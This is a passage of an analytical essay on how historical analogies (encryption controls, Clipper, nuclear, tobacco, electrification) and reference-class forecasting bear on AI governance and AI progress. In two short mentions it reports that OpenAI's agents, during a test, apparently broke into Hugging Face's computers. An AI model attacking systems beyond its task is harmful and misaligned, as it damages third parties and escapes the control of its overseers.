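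By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that export controls were losing them sales without improving security. That year a panel of federal judges ruled that the controls violated a mathematician's freedom of speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government lifted most restrictions on exporting encryption software for the general public.

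The controls left many people abroad with weak protection for several years, because Netscape gave Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a 40-bit version. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the policy. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites would still accept weak export-era keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

The Clipper chip was an attempt to allow strong encryption while letting the police read it. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993, mainly for telephones. It worked as follows:

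1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government agencies each kept half of it.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the permanent one.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and listen.

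The receiving chip would not work unless this block of data passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could find one within about an hour, giving the caller strong encryption that the police could not unlock. But the project failed mostly because nobody had to buy the chip. Customers gained nothing from giving the government their keys, foreign customers had even less reason to want the chip, and other encryption was available.

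People have drawn two main conclusions about AI from these episodes. One is that governments can't control AI models, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy. This argument is convincing for models whose developers publish the weights. The Biden administration seems to have accepted it, since its January 2025 rule on exporting model weights covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

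Encryption is a poor comparison for unpublished AI models because leading models take far more equipment to make. A competent programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption on a home computer from published mathematics. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies in the world can manufacture. Governments can't recall a published model, but the failure of encryption controls is weak evidence about whether they could stop somebody from training the next one.

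The other conclusion is that governments should not put controls inside chips. In 2025 members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. Nvidia responded in August with a statement against "kill switches" and back doors, citing Clipper as the example to avoid. In both cases, a secret way into every chip gives attackers one flaw to look for, as Blaze's discovery showed. As with Clipper, there is also distrust abroad. In July Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips already contained such features.

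But Clipper let officials listen to private calls, while a location check would show only which country a chip was in. Clipper's customers could also buy alternatives, whereas companies that want the fastest AI chips have very few suppliers. Clipper is therefore better evidence against remote shutdown, which needs a powerful secret key, than against location checks. Nvidia, which loses sales to export controls, had a commercial reason to treat the two as equivalent.

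### How the comparison steers the policy

Lawmakers who think of AI as encryption will expect controls to fail, and those who think of it as uranium will look for a material to guard. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 metaphors for AI and warned that they can shape policy before anyone has examined them. Examples in the literature include fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. Few of these comparisons identify a cause that operates both in AI and in the thing it is compared to.

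Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, military strategy, international agencies and the regulation of nuclear power. The most concrete similarity is that both technologies depend on a scarce physical input. A country can't build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can track both. Developers need advanced chips to train leading models, so several writers propose tracking those.

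The biggest difference between controlling uranium and controlling AI chips is that someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium, while someone who steals a trained model can run it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Tracking chips might therefore slow the training of new models, but it would do much less to control copies of existing ones. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material.

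Hatz replies to these criticisms that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from approaches that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. One failed approach was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study concludes that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in the leader's advantage.

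That warning still applies to AI only if states behind in the AI race, like those behind in the nuclear race, refuse terms that would keep them behind, which is plausible. Researchers who find that nuclear-style inspections would not work on software learn this from the nature of software; the nuclear case only prompted them to ask. Making bold proposals discussable is useful in politics but isn't evidence that they would work. Hatz also included only works that explicitly drew lessons from the nuclear case, so she was likely to find that it had some use.

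The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, looks at the internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and energy companies. Tobacco and oil companies knew more than the public about the harm their products did and had a financial reason to keep quiet. If AI developers are in the same position, the remedy is to make them disclose what they know, protect employees who speak out, and let outsiders check their safety claims. California's SB 53, signed three months after the report, concentrates on disclosure and protects whistleblowers.

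Tobacco companies had internal research on the dangers of smoking and denied those dangers in public. AI developers, by contrast, often talk openly about catastrophic risks, and in many cases they don't know what their models will do. OpenAI, for example, took days to work out that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring companies to disclose what they know won't reveal risks they haven't found, so the tobacco case is a stronger argument for publishing existing test results than for mandatory testing.

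Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting early, citing the internet as an example of how hard design choices are to reverse once other people have built on them. The engineers who designed the early internet gave little thought to security, and others have been adding it ever since. Changing a basic internet protocol is hard because millions of machines have to use the same one. Developers replace AI models every few months and can change the design each time, so the argument applies less to the models than to anything built around them that has to stay compatible, such as standards for how agents communicate.

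In a 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer compared AI with four technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He focused on whether each one required physical resources that governments could control and whether people agreed on its risks. These criteria are a better basis for choosing a comparison than a general resemblance, because researchers can check them. But AI fits different cases at different stages. Training a leading model requires scarce equipment, as enriching uranium does, while copying the finished model is like copying the encryption program PGP.

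Genetic engineering is the only one of the four cases in which scientists largely governed themselves. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants. Self-regulation worked because the profession was small and relied on one main funder. Leading AI developers rely on investors and customers instead, and a company that pauses may lose both to a rival, so the case gives little reason to expect self-regulation by AI companies to last.

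### Electrification and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use the products. Invention can be fast while adoption takes decades, because companies have to retrain workers, change their habits and satisfy regulators.

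In the 1890s, a steam engine drove all the machines in an American factory through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

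If AI follows this path, governments will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may develop powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and be hard to enforce. They favour resilience, which means strengthening defences such as computer security against harm from any source. They also expect people to stay in control, because companies have commercial and legal reasons not to hand important decisions to systems they can't rely on. The engineer in the discussion of Shapira's post made a similar point about water heaters.

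In July 2025, the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The forecasting group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Its reply argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. Unlike electricity, which needed power stations and new wiring, a chatbot runs on computers people already have.

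Its more important objection is that the danger could arise inside an AI company. An AI that can do AI research would first be useful to the company that made it, which could use it to build a better one without retraining workers or rebuilding factories. Electric motors, by contrast, could not design better motors. If AI systems come to do most of this research, the slow pace of change in the wider economy would delay AI's benefits but not necessarily its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to slow down too, because experiments take time and many depend on the outside world.

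In a joint statement in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI was still a normal technology, and that a system able to do everything people can do would not be. So they disagree mainly about whether and when such a system will arrive, which the history of factories can't settle.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. It came out of a test at OpenAI, so the agents behaved dangerously before businesses had adopted them. But the damage was a break-in to a company's computers, which is a familiar kind of harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen ordinary defences would have helped, whichever group is right about the next ten years.

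## How well forecasts from past cases have done

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Shapira, rely heavily on one past technology. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, tested whether people predict better when they have to find several past cases and compare them systematically. They first searched the literature and wrote to more than 800 members of professional mailing lists, but found hardly any evidence on how accurate forecasts by analogy were.

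### Experiments with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* that people stop looking once they find a case that supports their forecast. Their example was American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. A supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven in 1996 and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

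In their procedure, each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, describes how each is like and unlike the new situation, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also says which possible outcome of the new situation would match what happened in each case. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to produce the forecast. In the experiment, the rule was to choose the outcome that matched the highest-rated case.

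The experts forecast how eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, would turn out, choosing one of three to six possible outcomes for each. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover of a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' pay claim | 25 | 18 | 57 |
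| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The averages come from 106 unaided forecasts and 97 that used structured analogies. The researchers tested only for an improvement and calculated that a gain this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double that figure. Without two of the conflicts, the athletes and the water dispute, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to 5.

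Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted experts who couldn't think of a similar case as unaided. This slightly raised the unaided group's score, but it meant that everyone in the other group knew of at least one precedent, and these experts may have understood the conflicts better regardless of the method.

A single analogy helped very little. Among experts asked for analogies, those who had none were right 34% of the time, those with one 38%, and those with two or more 56%. Accuracy was highest, at 60%, in the 23 forecasts by experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. If forecasting AI is at least similar to forecasting these conflicts, someone who knows only how microcontrollers spread can expect little help from that comparison.

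Experience in managing conflicts did not improve the forecasts. A companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), compared the 106 unaided expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for those made with low confidence.

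The experts also did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 instances, an expert's own forecast differed from the outcomes of the cases the expert had listed. Those forecasts were 25% accurate, while the fixed rule, applied to the same lists, was 45% accurate.

But role-playing did better than analogies. In an earlier study by Green, people who acted out the conflicts in assigned roles made 47% fewer errors, according to INFORMS, whereas structured analogies cut errors by 21%. Role-playing suits a pay dispute better than a question about chip design, because the outcome of a pay dispute depends on what a few people decide.

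A fixed procedure doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing convenient cases. Green and Armstrong, who had already criticized climate forecasting, later applied their method to what they called the global warming alarm movement. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". One difficulty is that the description of the target affects which cases come to mind. Someone asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms, while someone asked about scientific warnings might think of the damage to the ozone layer. For AI, asking for past cases of "hype" would produce a very different list from asking for past "general-purpose technologies".

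### Why large projects are easier

Forecasters who have enough similar past cases can count their outcomes instead of picking the closest match. The set of cases is called a reference class, and the share that turned out a certain way is the base rate for a new case. Green and Armstrong retell how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team designing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of curriculum projects how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and the team's own project went on to take eight.

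The colleague had known this but hadn't used it in his own estimate. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned forecasting from past cases into a routine for public works. In 2002 he and his colleagues published data on 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost on average 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

British planners began using such figures in 2004. One early case was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, with a basic estimate of £255 million. Among comparable rail projects, half had exceeded their estimates by 40% or less, and 80% by 57% or less. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget therefore had to allow about £400 million (£255 million × 1.57). The planners' own figure, with their usual allowance for surprises, was £320 million. Edinburgh never built that line as planned. In 2014 it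 opened a single line, made up of parts of its original scheme, at a cost of about £776 million.

Edinburgh shows that even a corrected estimate can be far too low, but one project can't refute a forecast that allowed for a one-in-five risk of being too low. The method has done well in broader tests. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare it with the usual ways of forecasting cost and duration, and found it the most accurate for both.

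Project costs are easier to forecast from past cases than AI is. Planners can compare the final cost with the budget for hundreds of finished projects. They also have a good idea why projects overrun: planners are optimistic, and those who want approval have a reason to quote a low price. Both causes will probably affect the next tram line too. AI forecasters have perhaps a dozen comparable shifts in computing, and they disagree about what caused them and even about which side won.

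### Track records of technology forecasts

Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both correct and on time, which is poor for events described as very likely. But about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct. Albright attributed this to long, steady trends of falling cost and rising performance in those fields.

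Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018 when they scored forecasts that military writers had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about technologies with physical effects, such as explosives or armour.

These results are encouraging for forecasts about computing, but they mostly cover what machines would be able to do, while Shapira and the engineer disagree about how manufacturers will design products and what they will trust those products to do. A forecaster in 1967 could have predicted the price of computing correctly and still been wrong about whether the cheap chips would be general or specialised.

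In a 2013 study, four researchers, including Carie Mullins, compared methods of forecasting technology. They found that forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were the best guide to whether it would happen at all. Shorter-term forecasts did better than longer-term ones. Mullins followed this with a study of long-term forecasts in 2018. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed this kind of research in 2019. He thought it provided little evidence about how well people can forecast over decades, because many of the old forecasts were vague, few came with probabilities, and nobody had measured how difficult they were.

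How predictions are scored can change the result more than the forecaster's skill does. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009. He graded 147 of them himself and rated 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later graded his predictions for the same year, and about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". They disagreed with him about cases such as a device that existed but few people used.

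Two reviews from 2022 disagree about how accurate futurists have been. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that the record of futurists "seems fine", with Asimov doing well and Heinlein badly. The programmer Dan Luu scored a group of well-known futurists and found that most had hit rates of around 10% or less. He was strict about vague predictions, and he looked at different people from those in Karnofsky's study. He thought that the futurists who did badly tended to apply one big idea to everything, while those who did well knew their subject in detail.

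None of these studies gives a separate hit rate for forecasts made by analogy. A futurist who predicted home computers might have reasoned from the spread of television, from the falling price of transistors or from both, and the published forecast usually doesn't reveal which. The studies show that some people have made good forecasts about computing over decades, but not that they did so by comparing it with earlier technologies.

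Forecasts about AI itself have generally done worse. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judge that most earlier attempts were not very effective, perhaps because they had vague targets such as "machine intelligence". Their exception is a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Russell and Norvig had 30 years of data on a measure that everyone accepted, and they did not need to compare chess programs with any other technology.

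### Counting jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count how often technologies suddenly leap ahead of their past trends, instead of relying on favourite examples. A sudden leap in AI would leave people less time to prepare. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device takes it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is worth 95 years.

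The researchers counted any jump of more than 10 years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length, explosives and chess programs. The table shows how many trends contained each kind of jump.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 |
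|---|---|---|
| Any jump of more than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| Large | 15 | 39% |
| Large and robust | 12 | 32% |

All the large, robust jumps came from just ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

Large, robust jumps turned up in 32% of the trends studied, but the share among all technologies is probably lower because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. They started from around ninety suggestions, many of them from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and therefore treat their rates as a loose upper limit. The jumps occurred at a rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year, and they accounted for 14% of all the progress measured.

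The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that percentage had itself been rising, as the data suggest.

Some of the jumps have an explanation that counting them would not reveal. Aeroplanes gradually became faster, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When an aeroplane first made the crossing in 1919, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it now reflected years of improvement in aeroplane speed. A forecaster who had followed both range and speed could have predicted that jump without knowing how often technologies make them.

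Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't looking for sudden jumps, and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. If only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 4 in 50, or 8%.

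Sempere's sample is fairer, but he measured it more roughly. A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that the two projects overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having a big jump, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. When Sempere turned to AI, he raised his estimate for a large, robust jump from about 10% to 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He said he had not done this in a principled way, and a commenter objected that GPT-3 had followed a trend its makers already knew about. Most of his final figure therefore came from his view of AI rather than from the 50 technologies.

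### The dispute over the outside view

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson took the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring most of its details. He compared AI to the great accelerations in human history, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which had made the economy grow many times faster. If AI brought another acceleration of the same relative size, the world economy would double in a matter of weeks. He expected much of the world to share in the growth, as it had in earlier accelerations, rather than a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else.

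Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like the curriculum project, where the causes that delayed earlier teams will also delay the next one. He thought it failed when a new cause was involved. Farming and industry had changed how people lived but left human brains much the same. An AI that could improve its own design would change its own ability to think, so the earlier accelerations couldn't show how fast it would improve.

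Hanson answered that people can always find some respect in which a new case is different. He wanted theories about AI to use ideas that had already worked in other cases, and he doubted that Yudkowsky's had. This is a fair demand, because almost every failed prediction of a revolution came with a reason why this time was different. But Hanson's own reference class contains only two or three events, which is too few for a reliable average.

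Disputes of this kind easily turn into what LessWrong users call "reference class tennis". One side places AI among new technologies, most of which spread slowly, while the other places it among new intelligent species and points to what happened to other animals after humans appeared. Each side can keep rejecting the other's class and restating its own, and more cases will not settle which class is right.

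Kokotajlo, whose forecasting group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, proposed in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant predicting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other uses benefited from the good reputation that reference-class prediction had earned on large projects.

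Kokotajlo, a main author of AI Impacts' survey, still recommends reference classes and wants people to name the method they are using. In his list of replacements, an analogy is "like a reference class but with lower standards", since it may rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that description, the comparison between chips and AI and Hanson's argument are both analogies.

One reviewer of the post thought a ban on the term "outside view" was too strong, arguing that people also misuse the word "truth" and that it would be enough to ask speakers what kind of outside view they mean. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they distinguish arguments based on patterns, such as Hanson's, from arguments about how something works, such as Yudkowsky's. All three would presumably agree that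 calling an argument an outside view doesn't add any evidence for it.

### Two base rates for the same question

The choice of reference class can matter even among cases from computing and communications. For example, a forecaster might want to know whether AI will ever make a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

One reasonable class is measured performance trends. AI Impacts examined five that fit: the ratings of chess programs, errors in image recognition, and three measures of telecommunications capacity. None contained a jump of more than ten years. Another reasonable class is whole technologies. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) includes six related to computing. He marked cryptography and radio as having a jump, marked the transistor, automation and robotics as "maybe", and thought the telephone probably had none.

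Setting a base rate of exactly 0% from so few cases would be rash. A standard correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary jump and one imaginary non-jump to each class.

| Class | Jumps found | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance trends | 0 of 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| Whole technologies, counting only "yes" | 2 of 6 | 3/8, or 38% |
| Whole technologies, counting "yes" and "maybe" | 5 of 6 | 6/8, or 75% |

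The forecaster can therefore report anything from 14% to 75% without looking at AI. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since AI Impacts calculated its jumps and Sempere judged his from short articles. The classes are also debatable. The image-recognition trend covers only three years, and the three telecommunications measures overlap. Someone could add television to the second class or remove radio.

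But the two classes also describe different processes. Chess programs improved steadily because programmers kept refining them and computers got faster. The transistor was a different kind of device from the vacuum tube it replaced. The first class is the better guide if developers improve AI by adding computation and adjusting familiar methods, and the second if they discover a new kind of system. Using the "yes" count, a forecaster who gives the first class 80% of the weight gets 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 38%, or about 19%. One who gives it 20% gets about 33%. Forecasters have to choose the weight by judging which causes are at work in AI, as they did when they put a probability on a shared mechanism, because counting more technologies can't tell them which weight is right.

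## Testing a claim about systems that do not exist yet

It is hard to check a judgment about which causes are at work in AI before the systems arrive, as Shapira's claim that AI will converge on goal-complete systems shows. Nobody can examine such a system because none has been built. Shapira gives no date for the convergence, so the claim isn't refuted if it hasn't happened yet. He can also read "effectively" strictly or loosely. In the comments on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, he wrote that GPT-4 was already goal-complete over a larger domain than any earlier program, because it answered so many kinds of prompt well. Every better chatbot supports the claim on that loose reading, but a strict reading would not count answering questions about how to run a company as running one.

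Even a clear result might come too late. When the engineer asked about buses driven by goal-complete AI, Shapira replied that he thought people would be dead if such AI existed. If governments imposed the pause he wants, AI would not converge on anything, but that wouldn't show he had been wrong about where it was heading.

### The "not yet" defence

When people pointed to the limits of language models in 2023, Shapira replied that AI hadn't converged on goal-completeness yet, much as arcade games hadn't converged on programmable chips in the days of *Breakout*.

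This answer is fair, because a forecast about the 2030s doesn't imply that the predicted system already exists. But Shapira could give the same answer in 2030, 2040 or 2060. Suppose a forecaster thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. She expects that the convergence is equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years if the claim is true, and will never come if it is false. The table shows how her confidence in the claim should fall with each year that passes without it.

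| Years without convergence | Chance of waiting this long if the claim is true | Her probability for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 49% |
| 5 | 75% | 43% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 15 | 25% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% |

Someone who predicts that a system will exist within 20 years can reasonably answer "not yet" when asked where it is, provided she loses confidence in the claim as the years pass. The loss should be very small after the first year and nearly total by the nineteenth. If she instead moves the 20-year window forward every January, no amount of waiting will ever count against the claim.

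Shapira once came close to giving a date. In a comment, he listed the agents he considered goal-complete and added "probably AI starting in a few years". That was nearly three years ago, but he was talking about the first goal-complete AI, not an industry converging on it. He also didn't say how to recognise one, so people can argue about whether the agents of 2026 qualify.

The defence is also more convincing if the person making it says what should happen first. In 1976 a forecaster could have predicted that the share of new arcade games with a microprocessor would rise every year until 1980, and then counted the machines. Shapira does say he expects increases in how powerfully AI can steer outcomes and in how wide a range of outcomes people can ask it for. Both have increased since 2023, but this only weakly supports him, because people who expect specialised models to do most of the work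 also expected general models to improve.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson described a rule for ideas about things nobody can observe yet in a December 2008 post, during his debate with Yudkowsky. He called it "test near, apply far". He argued that new concepts are easy to invent but it is hard to tell which are useful. People should therefore test a concept on cases close at hand, which they know most about, and apply it to the distant future only if it works there. His example was prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Companies asked him whether these markets could forecast the distant future. He thought they could, but he told companies with doubts to try them first on questions where many results would arrive quickly.

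To follow this rule, someone who believes in goal-completeness could use the concept to predict which of next year's products will run on a general model. A second forecaster could try to predict this from price and reliability alone. If the first forecaster did no better than the second, Hanson would see little reason to trust the concept for forecasts about 2040.

Theodore Modis, who studies long-term growth, argues that technologies follow S-curves, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts American use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had offered his figure as a rough illustration, and a percentage of the population has to level off eventually. But his error suggests that it is hard to tell from the middle of an S-curve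 where the top will be. In Modis's long-running dispute with Kurzweil about technology as a whole, Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off.

The main objection to Hanson's rule is that nearby cases may lack the feature that matters. Yudkowsky thinks this objection applies to AI that improves itself, and he compares such AI to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.999 further splits on average, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. A theory could describe every reactor below the threshold of 1 well and still fail to predict what happens just above it.

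The history of the first nuclear reactor suggests a partial answer. While Enrico Fermi's team was building it in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons after adding each layer and used the trend to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. No such reaction had happened there yet, but their theory explained how it would arise, so they could check its predictions beforehand. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development can similarly say how much today's AI should already be speeding up research. A theory that predicts nothing unusual until the decisive moment can't pass Hanson's test, although it might still be true.

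### Working through one test

A test is useful if its result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. To update, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The claim that "general systems will displace specialised ones" is too vague to test. A dated version might be "In 2028, American companies will spend at least 80% of their AI model budgets on general models." The forecaster would name the survey she will use to judge the claim, and cancel the test if the survey doesn't take place or governments halt AI development. She would also have to define her terms, for example by counting a model as specialised if anyone has trained it further for a narrow task, and as general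 if the company has only written a prompt for it. Otherwise Drexler's supporters could count any general model with a prompt as a specialised service.

Suppose she thinks this prediction has a 0.7 chance of coming true if the broad claim is right and a 0.4 chance if it is wrong. The second figure is fairly high because most companies already preferred prompts to fine-tuning in 2024, and they might still do so in 2028 even if specialised models win later. The likelihood ratio for a correct prediction is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If she starts at 50%, her odds are 1 to 1, and a correct prediction raises them to 1.75 to 1, or about 64%.

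If the prediction fails, the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Her odds become 1 to 2, and her probability falls to 33%. Failure would change her probability more than success would because she thought success slightly more likely, at 55% overall. The two probabilities she could end up with, weighted by their chances, average exactly 50%, so she can't expect a test to make her more confident.

The threshold also matters. The figures for the other two thresholds below are invented too.

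| Share of spending required | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 64% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |

Someone who wants to look right will choose the 50% threshold, and will probably succeed but learn almost nothing. Meeting a 95% threshold would be impressive, but the threshold is so high that missing it would hardly count against the claim.

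The forecaster has to write down both probabilities before the result arrives. If the 80% prediction fails, a supporter may say that 2028 was too early. But if he thought so, he should have given the prediction a low probability from the start. If his figure was 0.4 whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1, and success wouldn't have supported the claim either.

### Looking for something to bet on

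The best attempt at such a test began in September 2021, when Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange. It started from a 2018 article in which Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He thought that technology has usually progressed in small steps when many people were working hard on it.

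Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Wright brothers, whose machine flew after earlier ones had failed. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI killed everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined a later discussion, explained that Christiano would see the same flight as a leap in height flown, which almost nobody had been trying to improve, but not in the cost of travelling a mile, which many people had. The two men could therefore agree on the facts of the 1903 flight and still draw opposite lessons from it.

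Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding a prediction on which they differed. Each believed that his view fitted the present world, so Yudkowsky expected that on any benchmark they would both look up the trend and give similar numbers. Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But both could see that this was an unsatisfactory bet, because Yudkowsky could win it only when the end of the world was close.

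They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that it would soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap in two years. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025, and in December 2025 Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. That looks bad for Christiano's guess, but Claude Code is a different company's product, and because the two men never agreed on terms for a bet, nobody can say who would have won.

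Christiano's one clear prediction about chips was that competition would erode Nvidia's large markup and that the company would do worse than other firms exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world. But Yudkowsky had made no opposing forecast, so the mistake is weak evidence about which of them understood AI progress better.

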